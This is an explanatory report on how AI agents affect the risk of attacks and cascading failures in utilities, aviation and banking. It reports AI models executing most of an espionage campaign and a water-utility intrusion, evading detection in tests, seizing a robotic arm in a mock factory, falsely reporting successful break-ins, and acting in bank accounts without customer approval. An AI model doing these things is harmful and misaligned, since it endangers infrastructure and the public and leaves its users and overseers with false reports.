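Irregular's other scores are more useful for judging how Astra would do against a utility that is watching for intruders. In Irregular's simpler tests, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. But it barely improved at evading detection, scoring 52% compared with Sol's 51%.

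### Tests with industrial equipment

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that sells security services, built an isolated imitation of a factory in Virginia to test agents on physical equipment. The setup had hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight of the company's attack goals. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

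The models received no engineering documents, only the boundaries of the networks they could attack and, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), some general directions. Unfamiliar equipment was less of an obstacle than one might expect, because a model can have manuals for thousands of devices in its training data, whereas a human specialist may know a few product lines well. The models also found a gateway with trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller they had identified. An attacker who controlled the gateway could send commands to the controllers while showing operators false readings, which would delay the switch to manual control.

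Some of the barriers held. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a switch set to local control kept a motor from starting remotely. Firewalls and the separation between networks slowed the models or blocked some of their actions, but the models often found another way. People had to approve each exploit and each physical action, so the test can't show whether the models would have judged those steps correctly on their own. The test also used a mock factory, which lacked the crews and spare pumps of a working utility.

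Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. Frenos, another security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best downloadable foreign model did so in 36.2%, and the best downloadable American one in 5.2%. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos said its study did not show that a model could choose a target or execute an attack without human direction.

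The wide gap between commercial and downloadable models offers little reassurance. AISI estimates that downloadable models are only four to six months behind in general cyber skills, although The Decoder reports a wider gap on AISI's ranges. According to Frenos, they are also well behind at planning industrial attacks, but it didn't name the models it tested, so outsiders can't check whether they were the latest.

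### What attackers have done with agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation that it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that its Claude model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. People chose the targets and decided when to go further, so the percentage measures effort rather than control. Claude also sometimes reported false successes, such as passwords that didn't work. Outsiders can't examine the records behind Anthropic's estimate.

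The best-documented case of an attacker using AI to look for a way from office computers to the pumps is an attack on a water utility near Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos, an industrial security company, studied 350 scripts and other traces and called Claude the "primary technical executor", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. OpenAI's GPT models did supporting analysis. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. Claude identified one computer as a possible link to the water equipment and treated it as a valuable target, but the attempt to get through it failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control systems. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

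Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the attackers who targeted Taiwan in July 2026 compromised at least 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to energy companies and the nuclear safety agency. Dream, the Israeli company that found the operation, said the agents had scanned the nuclear agency for weaknesses, which is far short of controlling a reactor. Its researchers suspected that the operators were connected to China because they found messages in the simplified Chinese used on the mainland. Taiwan's digital ministry said only that the attack came from overseas and combined manual hacking with agents, and did not estimate how much of the work the agents did.

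The FBI's alert of 13 November 2026 concerns ARTEX, a free program that many groups share. It directs teams of agents and can use models from several companies. Its author said it was meant for testing networks with the owners' permission and withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers had used it since at least August against targets that included energy and telecommunications companies. Some went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. Most of the attackers' copies that investigators examined ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, so the safeguards on American models would not have stopped them.

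IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that an October attack using ARTEX involved more than 2,250 attempted sign-ins through a cloud backup service sold by the software company ConnectWise. Some reports wrongly give that figure as the number of customers breached. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress confirmed at least 162 compromised customers, about 7% of that figure, and that Microsoft blamed a group aligned with China. CrowdStrike found that another Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. Criminals also use the tool. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks, mostly with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations. Even a success rate of 5% or 7% is quite good for an attacker who can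 target hundreds of organisations at once.

AI has also helped attackers prepare tools for industrial controllers. On 19 August, the NSA (2026) announced a joint warning that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against American installations of a widely used Siemens controller. The activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destruction, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. Headlines nonetheless described an attack under way on energy and water companies.

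### Outages without a confirmed AI attacker

As of early December 2026, no AI-run attack is publicly confirmed to have interrupted power or water. None of the AI-assisted attacks described above is known to have interrupted transport either. AI-assisted attackers may have disrupted other public services. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, were down for days after an AI-powered hack.

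Attackers interrupted water and power in 2026, apparently without needing much AI. On 26 and 27 July they hit the control systems of more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. Braham's treatment plant went offline and the town asked residents to use less water, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Plymouth lost communications with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but kept them running by hand. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities elsewhere in the country told customers to boil their water.

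The same month, an attack shut down a small British power station for four days. Suspicion fell on Iranian hackers, and the attack had no noticeable effect on the national supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). Researchers at the security company Tenable also suspected an Iran-linked group in the Minnesota case, though officials had not named anyone.

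By October, attackers had disrupted water or sewage utilities in at least seven American states within six months, causing flooding or a loss of pressure in some places. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. That doesn't rule out AI involvement, because investigators can rarely tell from a damaged controller whether a person or a model wrote the commands. They learned of Claude's role in Mexico because they recovered the attacker's files.

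### Is the limit knowledge or time?

Industrial-security specialists agree on more of the facts than their public statements suggest. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Dragos found that the AI used in Mexico invented no new way to attack industrial equipment and mostly sped up the use of known methods. Booz Allen found much the same in its laboratory. The specialists disagree about how much the added speed helps an attacker.

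People who think AI gives attackers only limited help point out that the Mexican attack failed at the control systems and that agents still depend on human decisions. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, said of the attack on Taiwan that "there's still a human in there somewhere" (*Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, The Straits Times). A group such as Volt Typhoon, which had been willing to work over years, would gain little from doing the same work in a day.

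Others expect physical attacks to become easier soon. Rahul Powar, who runs the security company Red Sift, told WaterWorld that AI would let people with little expertise target infrastructure "in a matter of weeks". The American agencies were more cautious in discussing the Siemens scripts. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes them as saying that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop such tools.

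Evidence from 2026 supports the second group's view when it comes to small utilities. An attacker doesn't need a new technique to take over a controller that is on the internet with its factory password, so the fact that AI has not invented one is little comfort. Attackers lack people with the time to find hundreds of such controllers and learn what each one does. If preparing an attack on one site takes 80 hours, a person working 2,000 hours a year can prepare 25 attacks. If agents cut the time to eight hours, the same person can prepare 250.

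To cause a regional blackout, an attacker would have to disable enough large, well-guarded sites at once to overload the rest of the grid, and keep them disabled while engineers worked to restore them. No published test has measured whether an agent can do that. The waterworks of distant towns hardly depend on one another, so 250 attacks on them would cause roughly 250 local failures rather than a national cascade. The towns would still compete for the same state investigators and repair contractors.

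Agents therefore seem likely to increase the number of sites an attacker can reach before they make any one large target much easier to bring down, which makes cheap defences more valuable. On 28 July, CISA and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts advised operators to be ready to disconnect vital control systems from other networks and keep them running, by hand if necessary, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). For a waterworks, that is often more realistic than the NCSC's advice to patch exposed systems within hours, since an operator may have to stop a pump to update its controller. But somebody has to practise running the plant by hand in advance, and Tenable notes that small utilities seldom have dedicated security staff.

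## What did the outages of November 2026 show?

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped airliners across the United States from taking off. Microsoft had suffered a long outage the day before, and the FBI published its warning about ARTEX, the attackers' agent program, that Friday, so many people suspected an attack, AI, or both. The FAA has since traced the trouble to a router (a device that passes data between networks) that a technician was installing at a remote radio site in Arkansas.

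### Four hours on the ground

The fault began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. A controller told Scripps News that a radio problem had stopped departures at one East Coast airport by about 3:36, and that two more control towers reported similar trouble within minutes (*FAA orders nationwide ground stop, citing 'extraordinary circumstances'*, 2026). The FAA halted traffic in Chicago, then announced a nationwide ground stop at 3:54 (The Korea Times, *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage*, 2026). The stop lasted 4 hours and 21 minutes, until departures resumed at 8:15, and was the longest since the attacks of September 2001. More than 3,000 aircraft were in the air when it began, and they landed safely.

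Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first said the problem affected all the regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA later put the number at 17 of 22 and said some radio frequencies and radar feeds had worked throughout. But the signals came and went on both primary and backup lines, so controllers could not rely on either.

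Counts of disrupted flights differ, partly because people took them at different hours. CBS News' *FAA issues nationwide ground stop due to "extraordinary circumstances"* reported at least 8,000 delays and 400 cancellations that afternoon, based on data from the flight-tracking service FlightAware. By 8 p.m., FlightAware showed more than 10,000 delays and 5,000 cancellations. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations for the whole day, 9,082 of them by major airlines. ABC News reported 9,132 cancellations from FlightAware, which is close to the FAA's figure for major airlines, so the difference between the two totals probably comes mostly from smaller operators.

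The delay counts are harder to reconcile. ABC reported about 7,030 delays, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* repeats that figure. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) gives nearly 25,000, also from FlightAware. ABC's count may have left out delayed flights that were later cancelled, but adding every cancellation would raise it only to about 16,000. None of these numbers isolates the effect of the ground stop, since there were also nearly 7,000 delays on the Thursday.

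The disruption outlasted the fault because pilots ran out of legal working hours and aircraft were in the wrong cities. Over three days it contributed to more than 18,000 cancellations and affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Reuters figures in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

### A router in El Dorado

Officials and unnamed sources gave several explanations within hours. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Friday evening that new security patches seemed to have overwhelmed old routers, while unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (both reported in McCrory, *Nationwide FAA ground stop lifted as White House rules out ‘nefarious act’*). On Saturday Duffy said that L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had been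 replacing copper lines with fibre. The FAA's later findings concern that replacement work, not a security patch.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the fullest account on 1 December, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the new router in El Dorado on 21 October. He struggled again on 13 November because the main fibre line had a fault he did not know about, which kept the router from configuring itself. He "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, which also made the radar and radio data that controllers needed unstable.

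This was a cascade in the strict sense. It began with one device and spread through digital dependence. The backups also failed, presumably because they used the same flooded network. The ground stop then extended the failure to the airlines through an organisational link, since the FAA chose to close the airspace.

The companies dispute who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Cisco, which made the older ones, found that L3Harris had put Juniper routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network when they belonged at its centre, according to *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, says its product worked as the contractor had configured it. These accounts of how the failure happened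 are compatible, because a flood requires both a router that sends too much traffic and others that cannot handle it.

CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* reports that L3Harris also took several hours to find the source of the flood, although its operations centre in Florida exists to spot such faults. An FAA employee helped to locate it.

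The FAA may have supervised the work only lightly. Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026) quotes a CNN report, based on unnamed sources, that such work once involved at least six FAA employees and now often involves one, who schedules it but does not approve it. According to the same report, a technician from an L3Harris predecessor misconfigured a router in Los Angeles in 2009 and disrupted 129 facilities. The FAA then wrote new safeguards. Bedford told Congress, "I don't think those have been effective," according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

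Bedford called his findings preliminary. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of the company, so an independent finding is still to come.

### Other failures in the same weeks

Matthews lists the failures that made the ground stop look like part of something larger in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. They were a mix of outages and security incidents, and the public evidence about their causes is stronger for some than for others.

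| What is publicly established | Incident |
|---|---|
| Faulty installation of equipment (preliminary finding) | FAA ground stop |
| Software problem | Interruption of some JPMorgan Chase banking services |
| Disruption, with no cause in Matthews's account | Daylong Microsoft outage; incidents at Apple and in the NSA's internal systems |
| Security incident, with no method in Matthews's account | JPMorgan Chase customer data |
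| Attack | Intrusions with ARTEX, from August onwards |

Officials found no evidence that the wider series of disruptions was coordinated or malicious. Independent failures can cluster by chance. Suppose a country has one major outage a week on average, at random times. Three or more will then fall in about 8% of weeks, and a year without any such week would be unusual. If major outages come only once a month on average, the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 9%. Nobody keeps a good count of how often large systems fail in ordinary times, and without one, a cluster is only weak evidence of a common cause.

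### Patch now or test first

AI is finding software flaws faster than before, including in PHP, one of the most widely used languages for websites. In October, government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after researchers disclosed critical PHP flaws, and two senators cited PHP's weaknesses in a November letter to the White House. Once a flaw is public, attackers can use AI to exploit it, so every operator has to decide how quickly to install the patch. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that operators face "two difficult, no-good choices", either to patch at machine speed and risk breaking essential systems or to wait and leave them exposed.

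An illustration makes the trade-off clearer. A hospital group learns of a flaw in its software. A breach would cost it $50 million, and each day without the patch carries a chance h of a breach. The patch itself has a 2% chance of breaking the software, which would cost $10 million if it happened everywhere. Installing the patch at once therefore has an expected cost of 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000. Testing it for d days first costs about

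d × h × $50 million,

if the tests catch every fault and the total chance of a breach stays small.

When h is 0.1%, each day of testing costs $50,000, so testing is worthwhile if it takes less than four days. If AI lets attackers move faster and h rises to 1%, each day costs $500,000, and the hospital group has less than ten hours to test the patch, which is too short for most organisations to do it properly.

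Staged release is often a better answer than either. The group installs the patch on a small share s of its computers, watches them for t days, then does the rest. Write q for the chance that the patch is faulty, C for the cost if it breaks everything, and B for the cost of a breach. The expected loss is

qsC + htB,

and staging beats immediate installation when

htB < q(1 − s)C.

The formula assumes, cautiously, that the group stays as exposed as before until the last computer has the patch.

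| Daily chance of a breach | Install everywhere at once | Test for two days first | Install on 5%, wait six hours, then the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $22,500 |
| 1% | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $135,000 |
| 5% | $200,000 | about $5,000,000 | $635,000 |

With these figures, staging the patch is the cheapest of the three options when the daily chance of a breach is between about 0.01% and 1.5%. When the chance is higher, for example because attackers are already using the flaw widely, it is better to install the patch at once and prepare to undo it.

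Staging works only if a fault appears during the waiting period and the first machines can't harm the others. The FAA's router programme met neither condition. The rollout was gradual: L3Harris had installed 400 of more than 3,600 planned routers, and only 69 were operating. But one of them, in Amarillo, Texas, had been in place for about three weeks before it also malfunctioned on 13 November, and the router in El Dorado could reach the whole network. In the formula, s is then effectively 1 however few machines have the change, so staging adds delay without reducing the damage. A limit on how many messages the network would accept from any one site would probably have helped more than a slower rollout.

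### Did AI cause these outages indirectly?

Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that organisations which rush out updates test them less well, "and that's what causes all these outages". On this view, AI is indirectly responsible because it finds flaws so quickly that organisations have to rush to fix them. The argument is sound but incomplete, and the calculation above gives it some support. It also fitted Mullin's first explanation of the ground stop, which involved security patches.

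The FAA found that L3Harris was replacing a copper line on 13 November because the line was about to be discontinued, and that its first attempt was three weeks earlier. No newly discovered flaw forced the company to act that day. An almost identical mistake also happened in 2009, long before AI could find such flaws.

A good deal of evidence points to ordinary decay. A review for the FAA in November 2023 called the network obsolete and warned that an unexpected breakdown could cut off a whole regional centre. In September 2026 a main circuit serving Philadelphia's air traffic control failed while a backup fibre line was already down (AVweb's *FAA Modernization Is Getting Smarter, Faster And More Expensive*). An earlier failure closed Dallas's two main airports to traffic for about five hours, and the FAA said L3Harris had not ensured that the backups worked (CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure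 is to blame for hours long ground stop*). Mullin later blamed the November outages in general on ageing computer systems.

Still, the administration is asking Congress for $50 billion to replace the equipment, so age is a convenient explanation. The old routers made the network fragile, but a new one started the flood. Duffy himself told senators that the new router was sound and "this was our vendor's error", according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Haste may also have contributed. CNN's sources said that the administration's effort to speed up maintenance had removed a step in which local staff worked through worst-case scenarios. If they are right, the pressure to hurry came from a modernisation programme, not from AI.

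AI was probably not an indirect cause of the ground stop. It remains a possible indirect cause of the Microsoft and Apple failures, but supporting that claim would require a published cause. The PHP flaws are the best example of the pressure Kaiser describes, which is likely to grow as AI finds more flaws.

### What nobody could know at four o'clock

While the planes were grounded, people considered several plausible causes. Several people on San Diego's air traffic control channel guessed that the Microsoft outage had caused the ground stop, but the controller said he could not confirm the cause, according to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ‘Extraordinary Circumstances’*. The National Weather Service also had nationwide network trouble that day, with no known connection. Others remembered the previous nationwide ground stop, in January 2023, when many feared a cyberattack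 but the FAA later found that contract workers had deleted files by mistake.

On 10 November, three days before the failure, the FAA had extended SMART, an AI-assisted system that predicts congestion from about 200 streams of data, to all 22 regional centres. When a reporter asked whether AI was involved, Mullin answered that "you just can't rule out anything at this point" (Carr, in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?*). SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection that same day, but this was weak evidence because nobody had yet found the cause. The FAA had stronger evidence. By Saturday Bedford saw no sign of an AI-related problem, and the agency then traced the flood to particular routers. SMART also sends its recommendations to people, who decide what to do with them. Ruling out SMART as the cause of the ground stop does not answer the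 questions about its safety evaluation and training that more than two dozen lawmakers had asked in October, as reported in AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.

An attack, an agent's error and a bad installation could all have looked the same from a control room. A flood of connection attempts can also come from a common kind of attack, in which someone deliberately sends a network more traffic than it can handle, or from an agent that keeps retrying a failed connection. Hindustan Times reports that President Trump thought an attack unlikely partly because no group had claimed responsibility. But Volt Typhoon's hackers went at least five years without announcing themselves, and a runaway agent would be unlikely to announce itself either.

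"No indication of an attack" is also very weak evidence against one in the first hours. Suppose officials start with a 10% suspicion of an attack, and an early search would find traces of a real one only 20% of the time. If the search finds nothing, their suspicion should fall only to about 8%. If three weeks of work would find traces 95% of the time, finding nothing should lower their suspicion from 10% to about 0.6%. Mullin was therefore right to keep saying "as of right now", but his explanation about patches that evening was premature. Officials who want to calm people can tell them which systems investigators have checked and which they have not.

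Emergency planners can prepare steps that make sense whatever the cause of an outage. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, and the FAA turned off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Both steps would also have been reasonable against an intruder. Restoring service is riskier because an attacker may still be inside the network. The FAA tested its systems for stability before it let planes depart, but stability alone would not have ruled out an attacker.

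Evidence also needs protecting in the first hours. CISA warned in 2022 that organisations may lose forensic evidence in the first two days after a cyberattack. Nineteen days after the ground stop, Duffy was still complaining that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs, while the company said that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. A contract requiring L3Harris to send the government a copy automatically would have avoided the argument. One controller told Scripps News that everyone was texting friends to find out what was going on, "and no one knows". Controllers needed an official channel that still worked when the network did not.

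## How could agents endanger banks and the wider economy?

Agents could do financial damage without any machine breaking, simply by acting alike. If many of them moved deposits out of the same bank on the same day, the bank could fail, because it lends out most of the money its customers deposit and can't repay them all at once. If many tried to sell the same shares at once, those shares would lose value. Agents could also misuse their access to customers' accounts. And many firms could lose their agents, or their payments, in the same minute if they all depend on one provider.

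### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs far simpler than AI agents have already caused a financial cascade. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

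At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the company sold them to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. It set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. According to the official report, the company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using people and several programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell. This time, the program sold 35,000 in about 13 minutes, more than ten times as fast.

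High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers but soon added to the selling. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. The high-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites official figures showing that they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

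That trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded to higher volume by selling faster. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands h more times within the minute. Those trades count as volume, so in the next minute the program sells a further

0.09(1 + h)

contracts in response. This is the m of the cascade formula. If h is 5, m is 0.54, and the program sells about twice as fast as it would with no reselling. If h is 11, m is 1.08, and the pace keeps rising until the program runs out of contracts. The real market was messier, but the sum shows how a rule meant to keep the sale inconspicuous could speed it up.

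By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, more than making up the loss.

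Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

CME disputed the emphasis on the fund's sale. Its response, quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), said the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. Neither figure supports CME's argument well, because the fund company had set the program to stay near 9% and much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The sale also caused the largest one-day change in any trader's position so far that year.

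Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. The official account drew on an early version of their work, so the two are not independent.

### Which features carry over to AI agents?

The fund's program followed its instructions, which did not take price into account. An agent told only to "sell this holding today" could do the same. It might also do better, because a model that reads the news could recognise that a 5% fall in 13 minutes makes no sense and wait.

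Thousands of agents might respond to the same information in the same way. In 2010 the trading programs had different owners and purposes, and some bought while others sold. Agents that run on a few similar models could all buy or all sell at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take correlated positions and act alike under stress. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

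High-frequency programs act in thousandths of a second, while an agent built on a language model usually needs seconds to decide. Agents are therefore more likely to take the fund company's role, choosing what to sell and when, and leave the execution to faster programs. Few agents may be doing even that so far. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes banks as cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. Crosman's *AI agents are going rogue. Here’s what banks can do about it* raises the possibility that trading doesn't suit agents at all.

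The trading halt is the most useful safeguard to copy. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in every market, and Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by an orderly reopening. But a pause helps only if somebody wants to buy when it ends. In the 2010 flash crash, buyers returned because American companies were worth about as much at 3 p.m. as at 2 p.m. A bank in a run has no such stable value to bring customers back, because those who leave early get their money and each withdrawal makes the bank weaker for those who stay.

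### Deposits that move together

McKinsey's *How gen AI agents threaten retail banks’ customer relationships* describes a hypothetical customer whose agent constantly looks for better banking products and carries out the transactions for her. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *McKinsey Warns Agentic AI Could Cut Global Bank Profits by $170 Billion* (2025), McKinsey thinks agents could cost banks worldwide up to $170 billion in profit, partly by moving money out of accounts that pay little interest.

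A slow loss of cheap deposits is bad for shareholders but needn't endanger anyone else. The danger to the financial system comes from many agents leaving the same bank in the same week. Suppose each of n agents has a chance p of doing so, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, which is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always agree. The share of agents that leave has an average of p and a standard deviation of

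√( p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] ).

With 100,000 independent agents and p at 10%, the standard deviation is about 0.1 percentage points, so the bank can plan on losing close to 10% of these accounts. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 9.5 points. A week in which 30% of the accounts leave is then a realistic risk, though it was practically impossible when the agents were independent. Once ρ is above zero, increasing n hardly reduces this risk.

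Bank runs can be fast without agents. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits. Deposit insurance, which in the United States normally covers $250,000 per customer at each bank, removes most of the reason to flee a failing bank. Insured customers still have a reason to move their money to a bank that pays more interest, and an agent can do this for them continually. Banks could delay large transfers, but news of a delay can itself start a run.

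### Agents in customers' accounts

In October 2026, Axios reported that large American banks had found agents they had never approved working inside customers' accounts. In most cases, the customers had given them access. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes the Axios reporter Madison Mills, who said that people had given an agent their password, against the bank's rules. In a few cases, agents also appeared to act without the customer's approval, such as by phoning the bank to complain. The agents were not hacking accounts or emptying them.

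"Unauthorised" therefore covers two different problems. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that cases where customers had shared their passwords were "in no way cyberattacks", though he thought agents with the power to move money needed caution. An agent that exceeds its customer's wishes is more worrying, and banks find it hard to tell the two problems apart. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) explains that an agent may connect through a data-sharing service such as Plaid, to which the customer has given a password or permission. The bank then sees what looks like legitimate access. Senators Maria Cantwell and Michael Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on advanced AI, that banks sometimes could not tell a customer's agent from a rogue one (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

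The banks' responses are similar, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* and CBS News describe.

| Company | Reported position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents that use customers' passwords |
| Citigroup | Bars agents from logging in; allows read-only access through approved services |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents; its chief executive wants a person involved when money leaves an account |
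| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents; is building connections that can read balances but not move money |
| Morgan Stanley | Reportedly blocks agents; says it has seen no rogue ones on its platforms |

Schwab's chief executive said his firm blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, a very small number for a national broker. Nobody has reported large losses. To threaten the banking system, the same fault would have to affect many accounts. If one assistant had access to two million accounts and a bad update made it send $500 from each to the wrong place, it would send out $1 billion before most customers noticed.

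Criminals could try the same thing deliberately. The Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank, warns that AI lets fraud reach a large scale within hours. It adds that American banks are allowed to share customer and transaction data with one another, which helps them freeze accounts or stop payments in real time.

Freezing accounts can also do harm. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that banks are preparing to shut accounts quickly after unwanted access and restore them later. If a bank froze two million customers' accounts at once, rent and wages would go unpaid even if no money had been stolen. Giving agents read-only access avoids much of the danger from unwanted access, because an agent that can't make payments can't misdirect them. It could still leak what it reads or advise all its users to leave the same bank.

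### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

American banks and their lawyers disagree about who would bear the loss. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, a bank must usually reimburse most of what a customer loses through an unauthorised transfer. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) cautions that banks may unintentionally end up paying for agents' errors.

The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) suggests in a white paper that customers could have to pay for their agents' mistakes. If a customer gives a card or password to another person, who then makes a payment the customer never intended, the customer may be liable. The association thinks the same exception could apply to agents. Its members would benefit from that reading, but the exception is real. It is unclear whether a program, or the company that runs it, counts as a person to whom the customer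 gave the password.

Purchases raise the same problem. In TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan Chase's business with merchants, says it is unclear who must put things right if an agent buys something nobody asked for. Some companies assign responsibility by contract. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the broker Robinhood offers agents accounts with separate funds, spending limits and a kill switch, but leaves the risk with the customer.

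That arrangement limits a customer's losses, which probably matters more than who wins the legal argument. Companies that build agents have little reason to prevent mistakes if customers bear every loss, while banks will keep agents out, even useful ones, if they have to bear the losses themselves. The developer is best placed to fix a faulty agent, but it doesn't clearly have to pay under either reading of Regulation E.

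### One provider behind many banks

Competing banks often rent computing from the same companies. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common cloud providers accounted for 73% of those named, and the three most common model providers for 44%. If one of these suppliers fails, many banks can lose the same service at once, as airlines and hospitals did when CrowdStrike distributed a faulty file.

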